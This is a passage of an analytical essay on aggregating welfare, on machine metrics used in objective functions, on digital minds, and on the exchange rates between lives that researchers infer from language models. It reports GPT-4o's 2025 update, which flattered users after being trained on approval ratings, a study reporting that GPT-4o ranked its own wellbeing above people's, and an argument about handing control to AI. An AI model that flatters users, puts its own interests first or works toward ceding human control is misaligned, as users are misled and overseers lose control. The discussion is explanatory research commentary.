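The story is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, and Mann accepts that this charge fails, but her own counterexample is harder to answer. Suppose A saves one person from death, B saves 1,000 people from serious injury, and C saves 999 people from serious injury and also cures a million headaches. C wins if the only alternative is A, and also if the only alternative is B. When all three are available, Voorhoeve's rule sets the headaches aside out of respect for the person in A and therefore picks B, although that person dies anyway and a million people keep their headaches.

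Mann would compare the options in pairs and choose the one that beats all the others, which here is C. If the options beat one another in a circle, Mann would choose the one with the strongest case against the option that beats it. In the first example, the headaches count for nothing against the life that beats them, while A has one life in its favour and B has 100 serious injuries, so B wins. This gives sensible answers in both examples. However, a service that could choose only between B and C would still cure the headaches, and would switch to B once A became available.

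Limited aggregation has trouble with ties too. In one of Kamm's cases, a rescuer can either save one person's life or save another's and cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm would toss a coin. Bourguignon and Mossé, in *How to Count Sore Throats*, explain this by fairness: without the sore throat, each of the first two people would have had a 50% chance of living, and a sore throat is too trivial to take that chance away.

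They show that the explanation also creates a problem in other cases. Suppose one death balances 10 severe illnesses, and 10 severe illnesses balance 1,000 mild ones. In a choice between preventing one death and preventing 1,001 mild illnesses, limited aggregation favours preventing the death. If 10 people with severe illnesses are added to each side, some defenders would switch to the second side, because its severe illnesses offset the death and its 1,001 mild illnesses outweigh the severe illnesses on the first. A single extra mild illness has then decided the choice against saving a life, which the coin toss was meant to prevent.

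Economists have found a more general conflict. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (2025) starts from two principles: one person's tiny loss shouldn't take priority over great gains for everyone else, and a great gain for one badly off person should take priority over tiny losses for many. Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved in 2010 that no ranking can satisfy both along with three other standard conditions. The 2025 paper drops the condition that copying the whole population shouldn't change the ranking. As a result, a policy could be right for one town and wrong for ten identical towns taken together, which is hard to justify.

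### Deaths for convenience

Norcross also argues that nearly everyone already trades lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives in the United States each year but make journeys slower. Most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. Those who do must explain why the limit shouldn't be 40, or 30. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) makes a similar point about coal miners, some of whom die horribly so that other people can have electricity.

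Defenders of Scanlon's view need to show that slower journeys differ morally from headaches. The difference may be that nobody knows who the road victims will be. Norcross replies with the case of a governor who wants to kill the few survivors of a disaster in New York. Dropping a hydrogen bomb on the city without knowing who they are would be no better than rounding them up and taking their names before killing them.

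The difference might instead be that a government with a high speed limit only lets people die. To test this, Norcross imagines Fred, rushing to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he sees a baby drowning in a pond. If he stops to save her, he will miss the train. Leaving her would only be letting her die, but it seems just as wrong as killing someone to cure the headaches.

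A better candidate is that drivers themselves benefit from faster roads. Norcross replies that people would still object to killing someone to cure the headaches even if the victim's own headache were cured first. This reply is weak, because a woman who knows she is about to die gains almost nothing from losing her headache. A driver who saves an hour a week for a tiny extra risk may well be better off, judged before anyone knows who will crash. Norcross's stronger point is that some victims never drive, including pedestrians and people who die from breathing exhaust fumes, and faster traffic makes their prospects worse.

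### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

The chatbot's safety check can be judged in the same way. If the risk falls equally on all billion users, removing the check gives each of them a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 40 years, an average loss of 1.3 seconds, but saves each of them two seconds. Everyone's prospects improve, so the company can justify the decision to each user without adding up gains and losses across people. Adding them up gives the same answer because the total is one user's expected gain multiplied by a billion.

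Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, develops this approach, which philosophers call *ex ante* because it judges a policy by each person's prospects beforehand. The *ex post* approach judges a policy by its outcome. One user will die and the rest will have saved two seconds, which is unacceptable on Scanlon's one-at-a-time comparison. Limited aggregation can take either form, since Voorhoeve states it only for cases with certain outcomes.

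| Who bears the risk of one death | Average loss per person at risk | Sum of life-years | Prospects beforehand | Outcomes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All billion users equally | 1.3 seconds | remove the check | remove | keep |
| 100,000 users with a heart condition | 3.5 hours | remove | keep | keep |
| One known user | 40 years | remove | keep | keep |

Judging by outcomes protects the victim in every row, but it is far too strict, because almost anything millions of people do, including delivering parcels and playing football, will kill someone. Fried (2015) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles of this kind work only in a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risks.

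Judging by prospects can be too lax. In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people to each have a day-long headache. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average, and running that risk is better than having the headaches. The second comparison is plausible because, at the EPA's figures, a one-in-a-million risk is worth only about $10.70, and many people would pay more than that to avoid a day of pain.

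The first step of this argument relies on outcomes and the second on prospects, so someone who sticks to one standard can reject it. But each standard has a drawback. If only outcomes matter, five million people must put up with headaches even though each of them would sensibly prefer the risk. Judging by prospects alone means exposing the five million to that risk, accepting five deaths on average to save one person from certain death. Frick accepts that prospects aren't all that matters, so the extra deaths can count too.

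The verdict can also depend on what the company knows, which is strange. If a cheap test would reveal which user is going to die, running it would oblige the company to keep the check, so the company has a reason not to run it. A government could also justify a law to execute two citizens chosen by lot, as long as everyone gained enough from it beforehand. Frick responds to cases like the lottery by requiring each stage of a policy to be justifiable when someone carries it out. By the time of the execution, the victims have been identified and have nothing to gain. No such stage occurs when a government raises a speed limit or a company removes a two-second check.

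That answer doesn't help with information the company could get but hasn't looked for. In the second row of the table, 100,000 users with a heart condition bear the whole risk. Each loses three and a half hours of life on average to save two seconds, but an analyst who spreads the death over all billion users will report a net gain for everyone. Before the company relies on people's prospects to justify removing the check, it has to find out whether some face a much higher risk than others.

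## Machine metrics as costs, as stand-ins for welfare, and as welfare

The chatbot's two-second delay mattered because people were waiting. The same delay in an overnight backup would matter only if another job needed the computer. A machine metric can enter an objective function for several reasons, and each can lead to a different mistake.

| What the metric does in the formula | Example | Mistake it invites |
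|---|---|---|
| Measures a cost | Electricity that a job uses | Charging an option for something that happens anyway |
| Stands in for people's welfare | Predicted medical bills, used to find the sickest patients | Pursuing the metric where it no longer matches what it stands for |
| Counts as the machine's own welfare | A score for how well a conversation goes for an AI model | Treating good performance as a life going well |

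### People charged as if they were machines

Electricity is a cost because someone else could have used it and because generating it pollutes the air. The cost of running a job is therefore what other users lose and the pollution the job adds. Analysts can miscalculate this cost by counting one harm twice, as the company with the extra sustainability penalty did, or by including harm that the choice doesn't affect.

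Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, compare the emissions of people and AI systems that write a page of text. An average US resident is responsible for about 15 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.7 kg an hour averaged over day and night. At 300 words an hour, reportedly Mark Twain's speed, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, so Tomlinson and colleagues attribute about 1,400 g to the page. For a writer in India, the figure is 180 g. A ChatGPT query accounts for 2.2 g, most of it a share of the emissions from training the model. They conclude that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a human writer.

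Those ratios are hard to reproduce. At one query per page, the paper's figures for ChatGPT and for BLOOM, another language model, imply that AI emits 80 to 890 times less. The headline comparison also leaves out the emissions of the person who types the request. Tomlinson and colleagues mention that typing it takes about a minute, and that a US resident's emissions for that minute are 30 g. Including them raises the total for a ChatGPT page to 32 g, and the unaided US writer emits only 44 times as much.

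The bigger problem is that the writer lives on either way. Someone who lets ChatGPT write the page still eats, heats a home and drives to work, so nearly all of the 1,400 g reaches the atmosphere anyway. The choice can avoid only the emissions from running the writer's laptop, which the paper puts at 27 g. Whether it avoids even those depends on what the writer does next. (The last row assumes that a petrol car emits about 400 g a mile.)

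| What a US writer does with the 50 minutes | Emissions that depend on the choice |
|---|---|
| Writes the page unaided | 27 g |
| Uses ChatGPT, then switches the laptop off | 3 g |
| Uses ChatGPT, then keeps working on the laptop | 29 g |
| Uses ChatGPT, then drives four miles | about 1,600 g |

Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that the time AI frees up may also lead to environmental harm. They encourage people to use AI for writing. On their figures, a page from ChatGPT does very little harm to the climate, but asking for one does not cut emissions by 1,400 g.

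The result may not hold for other kinds of work. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier research by the same group, which found that language models probably emit about ten times as much as people doing comparable software development by hand. Low emissions per page don't guarantee low total emissions. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) models the economy and the climate together and projects that AI will raise total emissions unless climate policy becomes stricter.

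A worse problem with counting all of a person's emissions is that it favours poor writers. The writer in India scores eight times better than the American for the same page only because people in India consume less on average. A publisher that used this method to minimise emissions per page would look for the poorest writers it could find. The full 1,400 g would disappear only if the writer died or could no longer afford to consume anything, and the formula would count either as an improvement because it has no term for the writer's welfare.

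Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a related comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (2026) reports that he accepted that AI's energy use was a fair concern and called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind and solar power. But he added that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", including 20 years of food. He said the fair comparison is between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a model uses once it is trained, and that AI has probably caught up already on that measure. *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised his comparison.

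The figures partly support him. According to Altman, a ChatGPT query in mid-2025 used about 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it uses that much energy in about a minute, and many questions take a person longer than that to answer. But training GPT-3, a model from 2020, took 1,287 MWh, about 76 times the 17 MWh in twenty years of food at 2,000 calories a day, although millions of people can then use the one model.

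However, a brain uses almost as much energy when it is idle, so passing the question to ChatGPT saves hardly any. The comparison also ignores that a company trains a model to get answers from it, and could decide not to, whereas parents don't raise children to answer queries. Twenty years of eating, playing and going to school are part of what people want energy for, so in an objective function they belong with welfare rather than with costs. Altman was answering a question about electricity, not proposing that people have fewer children, but an optimiser that applied his comparison literally would count childhood as a cost.

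### Medical bills in place of illness

Engineers often optimise a metric because it is easier to measure than the thing people care about. Hospitals, for example, have precise records of what each patient's care costs, but no single number for how much help each patient needs.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that a large US teaching hospital used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software used insurance records, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, so they could check how ill patients with the same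 score were.

At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Yet the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Predicted costs therefore understated the needs of people who had received too little treatment.

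The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost, instead of cost alone, removed 84% of the bias.

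The software would have passed a test of how accurately it predicted cost, and more accurate predictions wouldn't have solved the problem. The hospital had to compare the metric with a separate measure of illness to find the error. Spending would have been a good target if the hospital had only wanted to forecast its budget.

### Ratings in place of help

At the hospital, spending did not match illness even before anyone wrote the software. Optimising a metric can also make it a worse measure of what it stands for, as OpenAI found in 2025.

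On 25 April that year, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the problem in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model's training combined several reward signals, and their relative weights shaped its behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

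A thumbs-down usually means that something is wrong with an answer, but people also tend to reward agreement, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Ratings may pick out the best of ten answers that differ mainly in accuracy, but after training has adjusted the model to earn more approval, the top-rated answers may be the most flattering ones.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch this. The standard test results looked good, and people who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead. The trial was a weak check because, like the new reward, it relied on people's approval, which can't show that a model flatters them too much if they enjoy flattery.

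### A performance score called welfare

Some researchers go beyond stand-ins for human welfare, such as medical bills and user ratings, and give the machine a welfare score of its own. *GTALIGN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to treat each conversation as a game with two players, the user and the model. Before it replies, the model writes a table of payoffs for both players if it answers directly, asks for clarification, or does some of each. Training then rewards the reply with √(*U* × *L*), where *U* and *L* are weighted sums that the researchers call the user's welfare and the model's welfare.

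| Ingredient | Weight in *U* | Weight in *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Suitable length | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Little reasoning for the user to wait through | 0.3 | – |
| Correct use of the required format | – | 0.2 |
| Quality of the payoff table | – | 0.2 |

Like the hospital's product of lives and jobs, this formula gives zero if either score is zero and gives more weight to gains in the lower one. Zhu and colleagues also want the formula to be symmetrical, so that swapping *U* and *L* changes nothing. These properties would be attractive if the formula were used to divide something between two people.

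But *L* doesn't measure how well anything goes for the model. Correct formatting helps engineers, and a good answer helps the user, whose score already includes it. Even if the model did have welfare, there is no reason to think that a well-made payoff table would improve it. The model's side of the game partly represents the interest of the company that runs it. Under a flat subscription, the company bears the cost of long answers, but Zhu and colleagues subtract that cost from the model's payoff.

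The word "welfare" helps to justify treating the two sides equally here, and that affects which answers score highest. The choice of word therefore matters more than it does in game theory, where "utility" can mean any player's payoff without implying that the player feels anything. Suppose two answers are equally good. One is quick and of a suitable length but ignores the required format and has no payoff table, so *U* is 1 and *L* is 0.6. The other follows the format perfectly but is slow and too long for the user, so *U* is 0.6 and *L* is 1. The formula scores them the same, although the user would clearly prefer the quick one.

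In the experiments, the model trained on the product scored highest on "social welfare" on all four sets of test questions, which isn't surprising because training had optimised the same formula. On three of the four sets, a model trained on *U* alone scored higher on *U*. On the safety questions, it scored 0.751, compared with 0.622 for the model trained on the product.

The product-trained model did give better answers, which suggests that *U* isn't a very good measure of the user's welfare either. Human raters also gave it 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a model trained only to imitate good examples. But they didn't rate the model trained on *U* alone, so the study doesn't show that users gain anything from including *L*.

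The model's instructions don't match the formula either. They tell it to choose the reply with the highest *sum* of payoffs, each scored from about −5 to 5. A product wouldn't work on that scale, because a reply that scored −3 for both sides would get 9, the same as one that scored 3 for both.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a company could alter the payoffs to steer people towards whatever is most profitable, but they argue that the visible table makes such changes easier to detect. That is an advantage over a hidden weight, and renaming *L* "format, length and quality" would not remove it.

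### If machines did have welfare

Nobody knows whether any AI system has welfare. If one does, its welfare is more than a performance metric, and Harsanyi's argument for adding up individuals' welfare gives no reason to leave it out. Maximising total welfare can then overwhelmingly favour the machine.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare, seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".

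Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make such beings real. They find the word "monster" pejorative and prefer "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. They describe several ways in which a digital mind could become one:

- **Cheap living.** If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.
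- **Speed.** A mind on fast hardware might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.
- **Stronger pleasures.** Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because an injury can end all chance of reproducing in seconds and no single meal matters that much. Designers could remove that imbalance.
- **Easy wishes.** If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a mind could want only that at least fourteen stars exist.
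- **Copying.** Software can multiply much faster than people can.

The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that copying doesn't belong with the other ways of creating super-beneficiaries. A billion copies of an ordinary mind may together outweigh humanity, but no single copy is a super-beneficiary. This matters to anyone who, like Scanlon, compares complaints one at a time, because they can disregard the number of copies but not a single mind with more at stake than any human.

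It also affects which formulas protect people. Suppose welfare is proportional to resources, and one machine gets 1,000 times as much welfare as humanity from the same resources. Maximising the sum of their welfare gives the machine everything. Maximising the product gives each side half, even if the machine were a million times as efficient, because greater efficiency, like a change of units, doesn't affect how a product ranks the options. But a product doesn't protect people if they are greatly outnumbered and the formula multiplies the welfare of every individual. Each individual then gets an equal share, so eight billion people sharing with eight trillion digital minds would receive about 0.1% of all resources.

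Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a country pays every resident the same basic income, and digital minds qualify. As digital minds multiply, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the country instead tries to do the most good with each payment, it will fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. With equal voting rights, the digital majority would also control the budget.

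### What Shulman and Bostrom recommend

Shulman and Bostrom write that "from a simple utilitarian perspective" we ought to transfer everything to super-beneficiaries once they exist, and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful. This is a statement of what a theory implies, and they don't recommend doing it. They compare three ways to divide the world's resources:

| Policy | Super-beneficiaries | Humans |
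|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

They favour making C more likely and both A and B less likely. For a utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They suggest that for ordinary humans C could be more than 90% as good as A, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

The second estimate depends on how quickly extra wealth stops mattering to people. If the world became a million times richer, 0.01% of its wealth would be 100 times everything humanity has today. If welfare grows with the logarithm of wealth, people with that share would get only a third of the welfare gain they would have had from keeping it all. If welfare flattens as quickly as Growiec and Prettner assume for their cautious planner, people would get 90% of the full gain.

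A strict maximiser would still choose B, since 100% is more than 99.99%. The case for C therefore has to rest on something other than the total. Shulman and Bostrom say that C hedges against moral error, takes account of people's different moral views and makes conflict less likely.

They consider it harder to make the arrangement last, since humans would be greatly outnumbered. One idea is to ensure that most of the digital minds created are happy and want to uphold human rights. They ask whether designing a mind to consent is objectionable, and note that programmers have to give it some preferences. They also think limits on copying could be fair, because human societies would surely restrict reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes.

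### The charge that this reasoning endangers humanity

*Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that utilitarians at AI companies threaten human survival. The online discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The essay describes the term "super-beneficiary" as an attempt to make the utility monster more palatable. It acknowledges that Shulman and Bostrom stop short of leaving humans with nothing, but argues that the 0.01% left for humans still shows where utilitarian priorities lie. It says that utilitarians would almost certainly choose AIs over humans if they had to choose between them.

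That last claim is the essay's inference. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* seeks a future in which both groups flourish, and it doesn't endorse sacrificing humanity if the compromise fails. Shulman has said elsewhere that he isn't a utilitarian, partly because he rejects sacrificing everyone to utility monsters for a tiny proportional gain.

The essay has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on what those two philosophers want. Suppose voters decide to keep humans permanently in control, which guarantees human survival but achieves only 1% of the welfare that the future could contain. Handing control to AI has a 50% chance of achieving all of that welfare and a 50% chance of ending in the extinction of both humans and AIs. The handover has 50 times the expected welfare, so anyone who maximises expected total welfare would prefer it. An employee could reason this way without wanting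 anyone to die. The essay concludes that utilitarianism's influence is an "insider threat" that the US government should block once AI development depends less on individual staff.

The essay's evidence that people would act like this is thin. It lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect leaders of AI companies with effective altruism, a movement with many utilitarian members, but such ties don't show what anyone would do. It also cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. The essay says perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

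One commenter in the online discussion replies that utilitarians have good reasons to keep humans in control, because AIs might have no welfare, or lives full of suffering. Another adds that a badly designed superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of anyone's welfare. These replies are persuasive about AI today, but if AIs turned out to be reliably happy and well-meaning, a utilitarian calculation would favour them again.

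A deeper reply is that the essay treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong. The same commenter points out that impartiality would also have been unwelcome to slave owners. Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, questions whether our reaction to Nozick's example is reliable. If the monster starts out in terrible suffering, it may seem right to give it our resources, even though it is just as efficient at turning them into welfare as Nozick's monster. So efficiency alone can't make the original case repugnant. But this doesn't show that we should simply maximise total welfare, because someone who gives priority to the worst off would also help the suffering monster, and would refuse to sacrifice everyone to a blissful one.

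AI Frontiers recommends another theory, Eigenism, in which each person gives more weight to the welfare of those they are more closely connected to. A parent may therefore put their child before a stranger, and humanity may care about AIs without letting them take its place. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post that predates the essay, objects that Eigenism divides concern among identical copies. This division keeps a mind from gaining influence by copying itself, but it also implies that torturing a million copies of someone is no worse than torturing one.

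Eigenism also needs weights. According to the blog post, a person using Hendrycks's illustrative figures would give themselves about 360 billion times as much weight as a foreign stranger. At that ratio, one enjoyable meal for that person would outweigh feeding everyone in India.

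## Exchange rates inferred from language models

Eigenism's weights are strange but explicit, whereas language models come with no list of weights. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks also co-authored, is an attempt to infer such weights from a model's answers. It estimates, among other things, how many American lives count as much as one Japanese life in GPT-4o's answers.

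### From forced choices to a rate

No single answer contains an exchange rate. The researchers get one in five steps:

1. They describe each outcome in a sentence, such as a certain number of people from a named country being saved from terminal illness.
2. They show the model two outcomes, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B" as a reply. They ask ten times in each order.
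3. They assume that each outcome's utility varies randomly from one answer to the next, around an average μ and with variance σ². The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*)/√(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)). The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns 0 into 50%, 0.5 into 69% and 1 into 84%. A program adjusts the averages and variances until the predicted frequencies match the real ones.
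4. For each group of people, they fit a curve to the averages, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *N* is the number saved.
5. They read off the numbers at which two groups' curves reach the same height.

The researchers' main set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs. To limit the number of queries, they asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility.

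Suppose a model chooses between saving people from two invented countries, Arland and Borland, and the square root in the formula is always 1.

| Choice | How often the model picks the first option | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Arlanders or 10 Arlanders | 84% | 1 |
| 10 Borlanders or 10 Arlanders | 69% | 0.5 |
| 100 Arlanders or 10 Borlanders | 69% | 0.5 |
| 100 Borlanders or 100 Arlanders | 69% | 0.5 |

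If saving 10 Arlanders has a utility of 0, saving 10 Borlanders 0.5 and saving 100 Arlanders 1, then saving 10 Borlanders is equivalent to saving about 32 Arlanders, the midpoint between 10 and 100 on a logarithmic scale. The exchange rate is therefore about 3.2 Arlanders to one Borlander, although the model never compared 32 Arlanders with 10 Borlanders.

The rate depends heavily on how steep the curve is. Suppose the model responds less to numbers and picks 100 Arlanders over 10 only 60% of the time, so that a tenfold increase adds 0.25. If it still picks 10 Borlanders over 10 Arlanders 69% of the time, it takes 1,000 Arlanders to match 10 Borlanders. The rate has risen from 3.2 to 100, although the preference between the countries hasn't changed. A huge exchange rate can therefore mean that a model strongly favours one group, or only that it barely responds to the number of people.

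Real curves can also differ in slope between groups, and then the rate depends on how many lives are at stake. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get a single rate and drop any group whose curve fits badly.

### What GPT-4o's answers implied

By this method, GPT-4o's exchange rate was about ten American lives to one Japanese life. From most to least valued, the countries were Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The rate was also about ten Christian lives to one atheist life. The researchers note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

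The researchers ran the same test on quality-adjusted life-years for particular individuals. GPT-4o's own wellbeing ranked above a middle-class American's, and Malala Yousafzai was the only famous person on the list whose wellbeing ranked higher than GPT-4o's. The wellbeing of another AI agent ranked below the American's but above Vladimir Putin's. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o is somewhat selfish.

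The evidence for selfishness is weak because the test called the model "You", which usually refers to a person in the text that models learn from. One reader tried different wordings on the smaller GPT-4o-mini and found that life-years counted for much more when they went to "you" than when a note added that "you" meant an AI assistant. They counted for even less when they went to an AI assistant and the word "you" was left out. It is also unclear what a QALY would be for a language model, if a model has welfare at all.

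### Consistency and scale

The researchers tested 23 models on the main set of outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. Five were proprietary, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2, and 18 were open models from families such as Llama and Qwen.

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92% of choices not used in the fitting, compared with 50% for a program that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a standard exam of general knowledge. Larger models also expressed fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and the rate fell below 1% for the largest. Their utilities for gambles came closer to the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require. In the larger Llama models, the researchers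 could also estimate the utilities from the model's internal activity.

Mazeika and colleagues take these results to mean that models have value systems. The results do rule out random answers, but a model can answer forced choices consistently without expressing values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same kind of question to the populations of US cities and the half-lives of atoms. A model that knows more geography will rank cities by size more consistently, but that doesn't mean it prefers larger cities. The ranking of lives might similarly reflect what the model has learned about how people write about different countries. Mazeika and colleagues themselves suspect that larger models' rankings resemble one another because their training data overlaps.

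### Rewording the question

The reader who tested the word "you" also repeated the experiments on lives, using the researchers' published code. In the original wording, option A might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, and option B that 500 Muslims are. The new wording also stated who would die under each option, so in A 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and in B 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die.

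| Value of one life in GPT-4o's answers | Original wording | Both halves stated |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The rate between American and Nigerian lives fell from about 12:1 to 2:1. Even with the original wording, the re-run put a Japanese life at about six American lives instead of ten.

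The reader attributes this to the original question, which asks which piece of news would be better to hear. News that doctors have saved an American from malaria is partly bad news, because it means there is malaria in America. Someone could therefore prefer to hear about a Nigerian's recovery without thinking that Nigerians' lives matter more. In the conference version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues list a related limitation, which is that models may assume different starting points. For example, a model that assumed cancer had already been cured might assign little utility to news of a cure.

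The paper's first author replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world against a baseline, and that terminal illness, unlike malaria, occurs everywhere. The author added that describing the people as those "who would otherwise die" had hardly changed the size of the rates. But that phrase doesn't specify what happens to the people in the other option, whereas the new wording does. Someone dividing a scarce medicine knows that the patients who don't get it may die, so the new wording is a better test for predicting such decisions.

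Mazeika and colleagues also checked that utilities stay similar across seven languages, with typing errors, and under different labels for the options. They measured this by correlation, which can stay high even when exchange rates change a lot. In the Arland example, if the model picks 10 Borlanders over 10 Arlanders 60% of the time instead of 69%, the rate falls from 3.2 to 1.8. This would barely affect a correlation across outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the setting in which a model is deployed also changes its preferences.

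In the same exchange, the first author agreed that a model has no single utility function, and said that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to 1. The conference version of *Utility Engineering* gives no figures for this effect. If the claim is right, the published rates describe answers given without reasoning, and a system that reasons about whom to treat may behave quite differently.

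The finding is still worrying because, even under the new wording, the rate is 1.7 American lives to one Japanese life. It would be a scandal if a hospital used that rate.

### Newer models

Later in 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to newer models and other groups. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, a white person's life counted an eighth as much as a Black person's and an eighteenth as much as a South Asian's. In GPT-5's answers, all racial groups counted almost equally except white people, whose lives counted a twentieth as much as the others'. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 showed much the same pattern. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating everyone equally, which the blogger believed was deliberate.

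In Claude Haiku 4.5's results on the immigration test, "undocumented immigrants" had the highest value of any group, more than 40 times that of native-born Americans. "Illegal aliens" came second to last, above only the agents who enforce immigration law. The two phrases describe largely the same people, so the test can't have measured the value of their lives. It more likely measured how favourably each phrase is normally used. The rate between undocumented immigrants and immigration agents was about 7,000 to 1, and a flat curve could easily also have contributed to a number that large.

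Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the first part of the method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of people or animals saved, grouped by country, religion or species. On average, the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-back choices, and 93% of those about countries, so the consistency wasn't limited to GPT-4o and its contemporaries. A model that only counted the people saved would also be highly predictable, so the consistency doesn't by itself show a bias.

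### What a forced choice cannot record

All these tests assume completeness, the condition that the small-improvement argument challenges. If the only permitted replies are "A" and "B", a model with no ranking between two outcomes cannot indicate this, so no reply can be evidence against completeness.

Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of growing completeness, although a model that rated all 500 outcomes equally good would have complete preferences and no decisiveness. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it tested, based on choices expressed as a single token (a word or part of a word). This result is hard to interpret because the format leaves so little room for any other.

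Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always picked option A, regardless of which was listed first. When the amount was $10,000 it always picked the money, and when it was $1,000 it always picked the car. The researchers interpret "always A" as a way to express indifference when the question doesn't allow it. They average the answers over both orders, which turns "always A" into 50%, and report that this makes the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

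But a language model with no ranking between $3,000 and the car might also answer A in both orders. Adding a little money would help to distinguish this from indifference. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,300 and the car, but reliably picked $3,300 over $3,000, its answers wouldn't fit indifference. The random-utility model can't reproduce that pattern, because once it gives the car and $3,000 the same average utility, any extra money must raise the predicted frequency of choosing the money above 50%. The fitted scale is therefore complete by construction, whatever the answers.

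*Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer moral dilemmas with "Equal" or "Depends" instead of choosing an action. These options separate indifference from an inability to decide, though a model may also answer "Depends" because the dilemma leaves out something important. The study reports how often models give these answers but builds its ranking only from cases where they chose an action.

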